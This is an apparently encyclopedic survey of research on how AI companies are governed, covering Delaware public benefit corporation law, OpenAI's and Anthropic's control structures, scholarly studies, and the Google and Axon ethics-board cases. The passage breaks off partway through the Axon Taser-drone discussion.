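# Corporate Governance of AI Companies: The Research Field and Its Case Studies

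## What does corporate governance mean at an AI company?

Corporate governance is the set of rules and bodies that determine who directs a company, for whose benefit, and who can hold them to account. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, it determines who can approve or block a new model's training, pre-release testing and release. These companies differ in legal form. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are Delaware companies with unusual governing documents. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft are conventional listed companies. Elon Musk's xAI was a Nevada public benefit corporation for about a year before returning to the ordinary form, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), legal scholar Stavros Gadinis's comparison of the main developers. Delaware law governs the two most studied cases, so the mechanisms described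 below are Delaware's.

### Shareholders, directors and officers

Shareholders elect the board of directors, normally at an annual meeting. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board manages the company's business or oversees the people who do, unless the company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. The board also appoints the chief executive, as the bylaws prescribe, so shareholders who want a new one have to persuade the directors or replace them. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without cause, but if directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause by default.

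Committees of one or more directors do much of the board's detailed work. A committee can use nearly all of the board's powers within its remit, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. Anthropic's board, for example, has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* identifies its two members as the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Directors need not check everything themselves, because the Delaware Code protects those who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. An AI company's board therefore learns about a model's dangers largely from the company's own staff.

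Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* provisions, each share carries one vote unless the company's charter sets a different rule. Open Casebook's *Shareholder Voting* contrasts this with a political election, where each person has one vote. Dual-class shares depart further from the political model by giving one class of shares more votes than another, and founders usually hold the class with more votes. For example, if founders own 10% of a company's shares with ten votes each, and all other shares carry one vote, then for every 100 shares the founders have 100 votes and everyone else has 90, which gives the founders about 53% of the vote.

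A charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. Anthropic has a class of shares that lets a trust elect most of its board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that precedes a public sale of shares. The trust is a purpose trust, meaning that its trustees hold property to advance a stated aim instead of enriching named people. Nonprofit control serves a similar purpose. A charity, which has no owners and may not distribute profits to private persons, appoints the directors of a for-profit company, as the OpenAI Foundation does at OpenAI.

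Directors owe a fiduciary duty, whoever elects them. This is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organisation and those it serves. Care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and loyalty requires them not to put their own interests first. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, illustrates loyalty with the New York case of *Meinhard v. Salmon*, in which one partner in a property venture took a valuable new lease for himself without telling the other. The court held that he should have disclosed the opportunity and let his partner share in it. Delaware judges have added a duty of oversight, which requires a board to maintain systems to monitor the risks most critical to the business. A board that does not try to do this breaches its duty of loyalty. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* stresses that the duty of oversight requires directors to pay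 attention but does not require them to reach a particular conclusion.

In an ordinary corporation, these duties require directors to serve shareholders' financial interests. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Gadinis gives the example of Musk's offer for Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth, so the directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. Selling a whole company is an extreme case, though. In everyday decisions, Delaware judges rarely second-guess directors who are informed, have no conflict of interest and can give a rational business reason. A board can usually justify spending on safety by saying that it protects the company's long-term value.

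### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters name at least one public benefit for them to promote. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require the directors of a PBC to balance three interests:

- the financial interests of shareholders;
- the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects;
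- the specific public benefit in the charter, which at Anthropic is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

The statute does not rank these interests, and it sets a lenient standard for directors. A balancing decision satisfies their duty if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only a decision close to absurd would fail the last part of that test. The PBC provisions give directors no duty to the outsiders whose interests they weigh. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who gets the balance wrong has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. This affects whether directors may have to pay damages, because a Delaware charter can shield them from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. Delaware's courts have yet to define what balancing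 requires, as Latsonas notes, so boards and their critics are both arguing from the statute's text alone. The legislature did not clarify it this year either. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to only three sections, all of them elsewhere in the statute.

A PBC must give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of that progress. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or get outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it. Greg Curtis, who heads the nonprofit shareholder of Patagonia, a clothing company that is also a PBC, told Latsonas that he worries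 about this leeway in self-reporting and that PBC status can become a form of greenwashing.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million, so the dollar limit applies once a listed company is worth more than $100 million. Anthropic expects a valuation of about $1.5 trillion when it lists, The Standard reports. At that valuation, a 2% stake would be worth $30 billion, but shareholders in the listed company could sue with $2 million in shares. Ordinary corporations set no minimum stake for derivative suits (those a shareholder brings on the company's behalf), as Open Casebook explains.

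Listing therefore makes many more investors eligible to sue, but they seem more likely to complain of too little profit than of too little public benefit. Latsonas argues that Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue as well. But the statute's threshold applies to "any action" to enforce the balance, with no exception for public officials, so the attorney general's power looks firmer over a charity than over a PBC on its own.

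According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, PBC status legally allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to care. The text of the statute seems to support this. A PBC's directors have more freedom than those of an ordinary corporation, and how they use it depends mostly on who they are and who can replace them.

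### A delay that costs $2 billion

A hypothetical case shows where the forms differ. A board learns that a finished model could help criminals attack power grids. Fixing the weakness would delay the release and cost the company $2 billion in revenue, which for simplicity we count entirely as a loss to shareholders. The safety staff estimate that the chance of a serious attack is 1% if the company releases the model now and roughly zero if it fixes the weakness first. An attack would cost the public $400 billion, and the company would have to pay $30 billion of that through lawsuits.

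The expected harm from releasing now is 1% of $400 billion, or $4 billion. The company's own share is 1% of $30 billion, or $0.3 billion. Delaying would avoid this harm at a cost of $2 billion, so it is worthwhile for society as a whole but not for shareholders.

In an ordinary corporation, the directors may count the $0.3 billion, along with anything else that would hurt the business, such as lost customers, resignations or new regulation. They may not sacrifice shareholders purely for the sake of strangers, so harm that never comes back to the company does not count in their decision. If such attacks are a critical risk for the company, the directors must also have a system for hearing about them. In practice they have some discretion. If they put the chance of an attack at 7%, the company's own expected loss is $2.1 billion and the delay pays for itself, and few judges would question the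 estimate.

The directors of a PBC must consider the whole $4 billion, but they may then choose either to delay or to release. Shareholders would struggle to challenge a delay merely because the board gave weight to outsiders. A release would probably survive a challenge too, provided that the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and could give a sensible reason, such as using early revenue to pay for later safety research. Their legal risk is greater if they never consider the harm. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports Anthropic's warning to prospective investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value.

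Under nonprofit control, the answer depends on the company's governing documents. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier for-profit arm, which put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Under a clause like that, the $2 billion matters only so far as money serves the mission, and the directors must delay if they judge that delay would serve the mission better. They could still release in good faith if they believed that a less careful rival would otherwise take the market. Where the charity controls a PBC instead, the PBC's directors have the balancing duty described above, plus any priority the charter adds. According to Latsonas, the mission is meant to come first on safety and security at OpenAI today. A charity that dislikes the outcome can replace the directors. State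 attorneys general can hold the charity to its purpose, but its donors and intended beneficiaries cannot.

This analysis depends on the staff's 1% estimate. If the chief executive persuades the board that the true figure is 0.1%, the expected harm to the public drops to $0.4 billion, and even directors bound to put the mission first could reasonably approve the release. The legal form determines which harms count, but it doesn't ensure that the estimate is accurate or that it reaches the board.

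### Why researchers treat AI developers as a special case

Harm to outsiders is the most common reason. In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), by their account the first survey of the subject, Cihon, Schuett and Baum list effects on social justice, the economy and international security. They add that some people expect a future artificial general intelligence to transform the world, either for the better or catastrophically for the worse. Courts can make companies pay for some of the harm they cause. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a teenage user, and *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that verdicts like this turn product safety into a risk that boards have a duty to monitor. The jury awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube, which is very little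 for companies of that size. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

AI developers also need very large amounts of capital. By 2019, as Frazier recounts, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations could not pay for frontier models, and they created a for-profit arm to attract investors. The sums have since grown beyond what a charity could raise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the money Anthropic has raised at $141 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Any structure that limits investors' power must still attract their money, and they can press for changes each time the company seeks more.

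Insiders at AI companies also know more than outsiders. Companies do much of the research themselves. In 2018, corporate-affiliated researchers in the United States published over 50% more AI papers than academics did, according to *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*. Mandatory filings do little to close this gap in knowledge. Meta's entire AI risk disclosure for 2025, as quoted in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, was one sentence warning that its AI initiatives might not succeed. Microsoft publishes far more, but in a voluntary report that its chief executive and chief financial officer do not have to certify as they do the annual accounts.

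Other industries have these problems too. Banks can ruin people who never dealt with them, and drug companies know far more about their products than patients do. But both answer to specialist regulators that can inspect them and withhold permission. The argument for studying AI developers separately is strongest where no such regulator exists, because the company's own board may be the last body able to stop a release.

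### Where the subject ends

Much writing on "AI governance" covers questions for companies that buy or use AI, such as how a bank should check a lending model for bias or whether directors should let software summarise their board papers. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* cites a large advisory literature from management magazines and consulting firms, including a Boston Consulting Group survey of more than 2,500 executives. Much of this literature is aimed at companies that use AI, and it is only occasionally relevant to developers, for instance when it covers ethics committees. A company that adopts a model badly mostly has to fix its own operations, whereas a developer's decisions affect everyone who uses the model and many people who do not.

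Public regulation is harder to separate from corporate governance. Cihon, Schuett and Baum define corporate governance broadly enough to include how governments regulate companies, and they count governments among the actors who can improve it. A narrower definition that excludes regulation is more useful for asking who controls a developer. A regulator can order a company to stop regardless of who sits on its board, while company law determines who inside the company can give that order. Regulation and corporate governance overlap when attorneys general negotiate over a charity's restructuring, as they did with OpenAI. They would overlap more under Frazier's proposal for a federal charter, in which a single national authority would review and approve the corporate structure of each frontier developer.

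## What does the research cover, and which cases has it studied?

Research on the governance of AI developers is young. Between 2019 and 2021, a few scholars of company law and AI risk began asking who could influence the large technology companies. TIME wrote that such questions "seemed obscure" until November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Most corporate lawyers joined the research only after that.

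### Early work on technology companies

Alan Dignam, a professor of corporate law at Queen Mary University of London, came to the subject after a 2017 European Parliament resolution suggested a form of legal personhood for AI. People asked Dignam, a specialist in legal personality, how it might work, but he decided that the people who design and control AI systems mattered more. *Dysfunctional Design and Autocratic Corporate Governance via AI* (2019), his summary of the work on the Oxford Business Law Blog, covers Uber, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Google, Apple, IBM and Tesla. Dignam found that all eight had unusual governance structures, which generally gave control to a small group of insiders with similar backgrounds and close ties to each other. He wanted a state regulator to treat AI much as regulators treat medicines, and he wanted changes to the governance rules for technology companies.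 The journal version, *Artificial intelligence, tech corporate governance and the public interest regulatory response* (2020), makes the same case.

Dignam's description fits some of the eight better than others. The founders of Alphabet and Facebook hold a majority of the votes without owning a majority of the shares, but Cihon, Schuett and Baum call those two extreme cases in their 2021 survey. Dignam also leaves out OpenAI, which already existed when he wrote. His examples of harm were biased or opaque systems in lending, radiology and self-driving cars, so he says little about the frontier models that later writers worry about.

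### Nine groups with some influence

In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, Cihon, Schuett and Baum identify nine groups that can change what a company does with AI. Managers, workers and investors are inside the company, and the other six groups are outside it.

| Group | What it can do | An example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set policies, create review processes and committees, shape pay and culture | OpenAI tied pay to adherence to its charter |
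| Workers | Make design choices, and press managers through letters, leaks and walkouts | Over 1,000 Google staff signed a letter against a censored Chinese search engine, which Google later dropped |
| Investors | Lobby managers, vote on resolutions, replace directors, sell shares, sue | Amazon shareholders proposed limits on facial recognition sales in 2019, and lost the vote |
| Business partners and competitors | Set contract terms, withhold insurance, compete on reputation | Microsoft refused to let a Californian police agency put facial recognition on its cameras |
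| Industry consortia | Agree on standards, and lobby for the industry | The Partnership on AI advised Salesforce on releasing a language model |
| Nonprofits | Do research, campaign, build coalitions | The American Civil Liberties Union campaigned against Amazon's facial recognition sales |
| The public | Choose products, protest, vote | Google stopped selling its Glass headset to consumers after complaints about privacy |
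| The media | Investigate and publicise | The New York Times exposed Clearview's collection of personal photos |
| Governments | Pass laws, buy AI systems, support voluntary standards | The US securities regulator stopped Amazon from blocking a shareholder vote |

The survey includes three longer examples. In 2018, someone leaked to the news site Gizmodo that Google was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that used AI to classify drone video. More than 3,000 employees then signed a letter against the work, and Google's managers announced that the company would leave the project and publish principles for future defence contracts. Cihon, Schuett and Baum see a recurring pattern at Google, in which a leak lets other employees speak about a project without being the one who revealed it, and an open letter turns their concern into a specific demand.

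The GPT-2 case, about an early OpenAI language model, involves managers and consortia. In 2019 OpenAI released the model in stages and reviewed the social effects of each release before deciding on the next. The Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and nonprofits, then held discussions on publishing risky research and began writing guidance for the field.

The case of facial recognition is more complicated. Researchers documented bias in the software and nonprofits campaigned against its sale to police, but the American Civil Liberties Union judged its own campaign against Amazon a failure. After the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd began, IBM announced that it would stop selling the technology to police forces, and Amazon and Microsoft soon did the same. Cihon, Schuett and Baum accept that each company might have acted without the others, though Microsoft's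 president referred to the other two.

The survey also records three employee requests that managers refused at the time. In 2018 Microsoft employees asked the company to abandon its bid for a military cloud contract, hundreds of Amazon employees asked their company to stop selling facial recognition to police, and about 6,000 asked it to stop using AI for oil extraction. The survey doesn't test why Google's staff did better, but it suggests that AI engineers in general had leverage because they were scarce and hard to replace. It warns that this leverage could fade as more people train for the work.

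Cihon, Schuett and Baum divide an AI system's life into design, testing, launch and operation. The public and the media mostly react to systems already in use, because they rarely see the earlier stages. Employees can influence a system from the start. So if a model is dangerous before its release, most of the groups in the table will learn of the danger late unless an employee tells them.

The survey doesn't assess how well any of these methods work. A summary by Baum's institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2021), confirms this and leaves the task to later research, but adds that managers are often especially influential. The summary also corrects the survey's claim that corporate researchers publish more AI papers than academics, when in fact academics publish substantially more. The mistake weakens one argument for treating companies as the centre of AI research, but the main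 reason to study their governance is that they train and release the largest models.

### Borrowing from risk management

Another group of papers, dating from late 2022 onward, addresses the more practical question of which committees, reporting lines and checks a developer should have. These papers use institutional design: they take an arrangement that works in another industry and adapt it to the ways AI risks differ. Most circulate first as preprints, and some later appear in risk or ethics journals.

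*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies a model common in banking. The teams that build and run a product manage its risks, specialists in risk and compliance set rules and watch those teams, and internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for the auditors in particular, partly because dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone noticing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses how a company would set one up. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) covers the choices a company faces when creating such a board.

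*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper mainly about whether developers should publish their models, suggests a more radical design. An AI company could become a public benefit corporation and give a purpose trust a golden share, a nominal share that can outvote all the others. A committee would run the trust, with members either chosen from the public by lottery or elected by the company's stakeholders. Anthropic's trust also holds a special share, but its trustees choose their own successors.

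The evidence in this work is mostly by analogy with other industries, which have plenty of experience with internal audit, a practice that dates back to the 1930s. According to the 2025 paper, independent assurance at AI developers still covers only narrow technical matters. These designs therefore seem to be well-founded proposals that AI companies have barely tried.

### Corporate law after November 2023

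OpenAI's crisis involved a board, a chief executive and a large investor, all familiar to corporate lawyers, but the company's legal structure was unfamiliar. The first publications were short commentaries. In the Harvard Business Review, Tallarita's *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) drew five lessons and a "dire warning" from the episode. Posts followed on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. In January 2024, Peregrine, Louthian and Elson offered lessons for boards in any sector. That March, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz complained that the press had focused on the wrong actor and missed the story of the nonprofit.

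The longer articles took more than a year to appear. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) compare OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with an ordinary startup, where venture capital investors take board seats and often hold most of the votes. They ask whether the unusual structures serve the companies' stated missions, and whether founders who write a public purpose into the structure neglect ordinary governance. They propose a new law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's board both have safety committees now, so the law would mostly require those two companies to keep doing what they already do voluntarily.

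*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, described scholarly reactions to the two companies' structures as "still forthcoming". It argues that employees and business partners with a stake in future profits can pull a company away from its mission. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 survey, which mostly presents employees as a check on management. Both accounts depend on skilled staff being hard to replace. Google's staff used that power to oppose a military contract, and OpenAI's staff used it to bring back a chief executive whom the board had removed. Whether employees support a company's mission or weaken it probably depends on their beliefs and their financial stake in the company, and few of these studies measure either.

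Other articles address different questions about the same companies. Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, treat chatbots as part of the public's supply of knowledge and ask how a company's legal form affects the chatbots' integrity. Their later post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026), presents Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI as a test of whether a company that mixes profit with a public purpose can keep its commitments. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, gives the name "Aligned Structuring" to arrangements like OpenAI's original one, which combined nonprofit control with caps on investors' returns and a duty to put safety before profit. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, compare AI companies with the ice-cream maker Ben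 & Jerry's.

All of these authors rely mainly on legal analysis. They read charters, contracts, statutes and court filings, compare them with press accounts of what happened, and reason about what each party could do next. They usually publish in American law reviews and on law-school blogs. Legal analysis is good for establishing who holds a power on paper, but less useful for judging whether anyone would use it, since board minutes and private negotiations rarely become public outside a lawsuit.

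Some recent work extends the field beyond boards and shares. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) examines Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, and what right a company has to write it. The article draws on a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for a model. The researchers trained a model on the public's version, which put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility than Anthropic's own. The article concludes that public participation is technically feasible and that public institutions should have the authority to write such rules. The experiment supports the claim about feasibility but cannot show who should have the authority, and a company that runs such an exercise can still decide what to do with the result.

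### Scoring what companies publish

Scorecards compare companies' published commitments with a common standard. Nonprofits did this before the AI boom. The 2021 survey mentions Ranking Digital Rights, which reports on technology companies' human rights records. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies a similar method to developers' policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. It breaks governance into weighted criteria and supports each percentage score with quotations.

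One of its criteria is whether any body outside the board oversees decisions. Anthropic scored 75% on this because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the supporting quotations, executives will share a deployment decision with the board and the trust before going ahead, and the company consults the trust on policy changes. Neither passage gives the trust the power to stop a deployment, so the score alone does not show who can block one.

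### The argument that corporate law already regulates AI

Stavros Gadinis gives corporate law a much larger role. In *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, he argues that corporate law already works as AI law, although nobody designed it to, because companies make the most consequential decisions about training, testing and release internally.

He names three mechanisms that limit a company: its legal form, the duty of oversight and securities law. A company can satisfy all three and still be as cautious or reckless as it likes. Securities law penalises false claims to investors, and he cites recent cases. Cerence, which makes voice assistants for cars, paid $30 million in 2024 to settle claims that it had overstated how many customers used its AI. In a case over General Motors' Cruise robotaxis, a judge let a complaint about the phrase "human out of the loop" proceed, because remote operators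 had stepped in every four to five miles, but dismissed complaints about the vaguer "fully driverless".

Gadinis argues that the content of AI governance comes from what he calls corporate ordering. Companies write rules for themselves, the rules spread through the industry, and legislators eventually turn them into law. His main example is Microsoft. A committee of about 40 senior researchers and engineers develops the company's AI doctrine, and an internal standard turns six principles into binding rules for products. Staff submit risky uses for review, and the hardest cases can reach the chief executive. Microsoft has handled more than 900 submissions, about 300 of them in 2023. By early 2025, more than 400 people there worked on responsible AI, about half of them full-time in a dedicated office.

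Gadinis argues that the European Union's AI Act largely reproduces this architecture. This is possible, since Microsoft's committee wrote its principles in 2018 and the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021. But the resemblance is weak evidence of copying, because rule-writing, case review and monitoring are also standard parts of compliance in banking and medicine, and both Microsoft and the Commission could have taken them from there.

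A sceptic could also question the word "regulates". If the law leaves the content of the rules to companies, Gadinis has arguably described self-regulation within some legal limits. His own example of failure gives this objection some support. By his account, in June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a user who was planning gun violence. A safety team urged the company to tell the authorities, but its leaders closed the account instead, because the case did not meet an internal threshold of "credible and imminent" danger. The user later carried out a shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. OpenAI's leaders appear to have followed the company's rule, but no outside authority had reviewed the threshold beforehand. Seven lawsuits over the decision are now before the courts.

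AI policy researchers have also become interested in companies, for technical reasons. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that much recent progress comes from what people do with a finished model, such as giving it tools or letting it compute for longer, so tests before release catch fewer of the dangers. One remedy they propose is "entity governance", which means governing the organisation that provides the model. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, which such rules would cover.

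### The cases

The same few companies recur across these studies. The table also includes Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*, a commentary that treats a dispute over military work as a governance case.

| Company | Body or event | Years | Main studies | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight US technology companies | Control by insiders | 2019–2020 | Dignam | Comparative legal analysis |
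| Google | Project Maven | 2018 | *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* | Survey of examples |
| Google | External advisory council on AI | 2019 | *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* | Survey of examples |
| Axon | Ethics board on policing technology | 2018–2022 | *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* | Survey of examples |
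| Amazon, IBM, Microsoft | Facial recognition for police | 2018–2020 | *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* | Survey of examples |
| OpenAI | Staged release of GPT-2 | 2019 | *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* | Survey of examples |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman | 2023 | Fan and Nguyen; *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*; Fried and Reiter | Legal case study |
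| OpenAI | Restructuring as a public benefit corporation | 2024–2025 | Weiss; Fried and Reiter | Legal analysis |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2023– | *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*; Fried and Reiter; *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Legal analysis; document scoring |
| Anthropic | Constitution for its models | 2023– | *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* | Legal analysis |
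| Anthropic | Dispute with the Pentagon | 2026 | Bloomberg Government | Commentary |
| xAI | Choice of legal form | 2023–2024 | Fan and Nguyen; *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* | Legal case study |
| Microsoft | Internal review system | 2018– | *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* | Legal case study |
| Ben & Jerry's | Independent directors under Unilever | 2000–2025 | Fried and Reiter | Comparison from another industry |

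OpenAI and Anthropic account for half of the rows on AI developers and most of the law-review pages. Several articles study the same boardroom crisis, so together they provide evidence from only one case. Fried and Reiter count only three firms that have ever let self-appointed people override investors for the sake of a mission, and one of the three is an ice cream company, not an AI developer.

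Studies cover the largest listed companies less than their size would suggest. Meta appears mainly as a company that discloses little. Early work on employee protest and founders' votes includes Alphabet. Gadinis thinks Alphabet's internal system is closer to Microsoft's than its reputation implies, but no study in the table focuses on that system.

### Developers outside the United States

Every company in the table is American. Dignam wrote in 2019 that leading AI development had split between the United States and China, yet all eight companies he examined were American. The 2021 survey covers European regulation closely, but its corporate examples come mostly from Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. Britain appears mainly through DeepMind, which Alphabet owns.

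Comparative work on company law includes Wang and Ke's *Toward Digital Corporate Law* (2024), which compares how Chinese and American law respond to new technology, including its effect on directors' duties. A related post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do We Need a Digital Corporate Law?* (2025), extends the comparison to Europe. Like the essay *Self-Driving Corporations?*, both concern how AI affects companies in general. They do not examine who controls a developer such as DeepSeek.

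This gap matters because Chinese models compete with American ones. Goemans and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using more computation per answer. Conclusions about directors of Delaware companies may not apply to DeepSeek. Chinese company law, for instance, provides for Communist Party organisations inside companies, so a study of who controls a Chinese company would have to look beyond its directors and shareholders.

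Researchers could also use European company law to test some of the ideas above. Large German companies have employee representatives on their supervisory boards, which gives staff a formal vote, whereas Google's employees had only leaks and petitions. Foundations own or control companies more often in many European countries than in the United States. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises studies finding that such firms are relatively profitable and can keep to a founding purpose, especially where the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers and think of themselves as owners. Novo Nordisk and IKEA are familiar examples. Neither has had to raise money on the scale of a frontier AI developer, so their record is more useful for studying how a foundation supervises managers than how it copes with new investors.

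## What happened to the ethics boards that AI companies set up?

An ethics board is outside the chain of authority that runs from shareholders through directors to the chief executive. Universities and hospitals have long used similar bodies to review research on people, and technology companies began copying them in the 2010s. A company can create an ethics board without changing its charter or asking its shareholders, and can usually close one just as easily.

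### Google's external council

Google closed one board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), after nine days. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, announced the council at a conference in San Francisco on 26 March 2019. He said it would review the company's projects and plans, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) described the role more vaguely, as considering hard questions arising under the company's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness, and providing "diverse perspectives". Google planned four meetings that year, starting in April, and a public summary of the discussions.

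All eight members came from outside the company. They included the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. The appointments of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran an automation company with defence business, were controversial. The council was not a legal entity, and its members spoke only for themselves. It could make recommendations, which Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019) described as meant for Google and for other companies and researchers.

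Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter demanding James's removal because of her views on transgender people, gay rights and immigration (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*). Acquisti withdrew, and on 4 April Google ended the council, apparently before it had met, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

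Critics of the industry were then starting to talk about ethics washing, in which a company displays its ethics through principles, boards or reports without changing its conduct. Google's council was an obvious target for this charge, because Google had picked it and it had only four meetings a year and no power over products. Google replied that it would keep working responsibly on the issues AI raises and find other ways of getting outside opinions. The charge is hard to judge here because the council never gave Google any advice to follow or ignore.

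Researchers who study board design cite ATEAC mainly as a failure in choosing members. That seems right, although a politically mixed membership was a reasonable aim for a body meant to offer varied views. Google had published no procedure for settling a dispute over one member, so the dispute spread to the whole council. The staff letter worked much as the earlier one against Project Maven had, but this time employees used their leverage against a body meant to restrain the company. Google appears not to have set up another external council of this kind.

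### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon makes Tasers and is the dominant American supplier of police body cameras. It does not build frontier models, but its ethics board is the best documented of the five cases because members published reports while the board existed and a long account after it ended.

Axon (2018) announced the board on 26 April 2018. Its mission was to give expert guidance on AI products, particularly on their effect on communities. The eight founding members included AI researchers, privacy specialists, a police chief, a sheriff and Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University who later chaired the board. The board was to meet twice a year, and Axon promised one or two public reports annually. The board had no separate legal form, and its staff came from the Policing Project, a centre Friedman founded at his university's law school.

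Some outsiders doubted from the start that Axon's ethics board would matter. Laura Moy of Georgetown Law told Route Fifty in *Artificial Intelligence for Policing Stirs Ethics Concerns* (2018) that it was too early to know whether the board would have the power to limit Axon's products. The board was advisory and had no formal power to do so, though its operating principles required Axon to consult it before certain steps. Members signed non-disclosure agreements in return for seeing products that the company had not yet announced.

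In its first report, in June 2019, Axon's AI ethics board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. In an October report, the board called for regulation of automated licence plate readers, which Axon was planning to sell. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members also credited the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

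The board's influence on the facial recognition decision is less certain. At the time, Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, cited both ethical reasons and the technology's limitations, in remarks quoted in Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). A company loses little by forgoing a feature that doesn't work well yet. Still, Axon's customers wanted the feature, and the board gave the company a public reason to refuse them.

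The harder test began in 2021, when Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023), in *Axon's Project ION*, describe more than a year of work on it. The board narrowed the question to the use it found most persuasive. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so police facing an armed person often use a gun instead, and a remotely fired Taser might save that person's life without endangering an officer. The board then designed a pilot programme with the strictest safeguards it could devise:

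- a human would decide on every shot, and a supervisor would have to confirm it before the weapon could fire;
- police forces would need approval from legislators before using the drones;
- the public would get a record of each incident, including video;
- Axon would be able to disable the product if a customer misused it.

Members also asked whether Tasers reduce the use of force at all, and Axon paid for a literature review. Only three of the studies it found offered evidence about cause and effect, and their results conflicted. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, with no matching fall in the use of guns. In a British study, police used force 23% more often on shifts with Taser-equipped officers, but the researchers had not assigned the Tasers at random. A study of Las Vegas officers suggested that Tasers replaced some uses of more serious force,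 but only in training exercises, where nobody was in danger.

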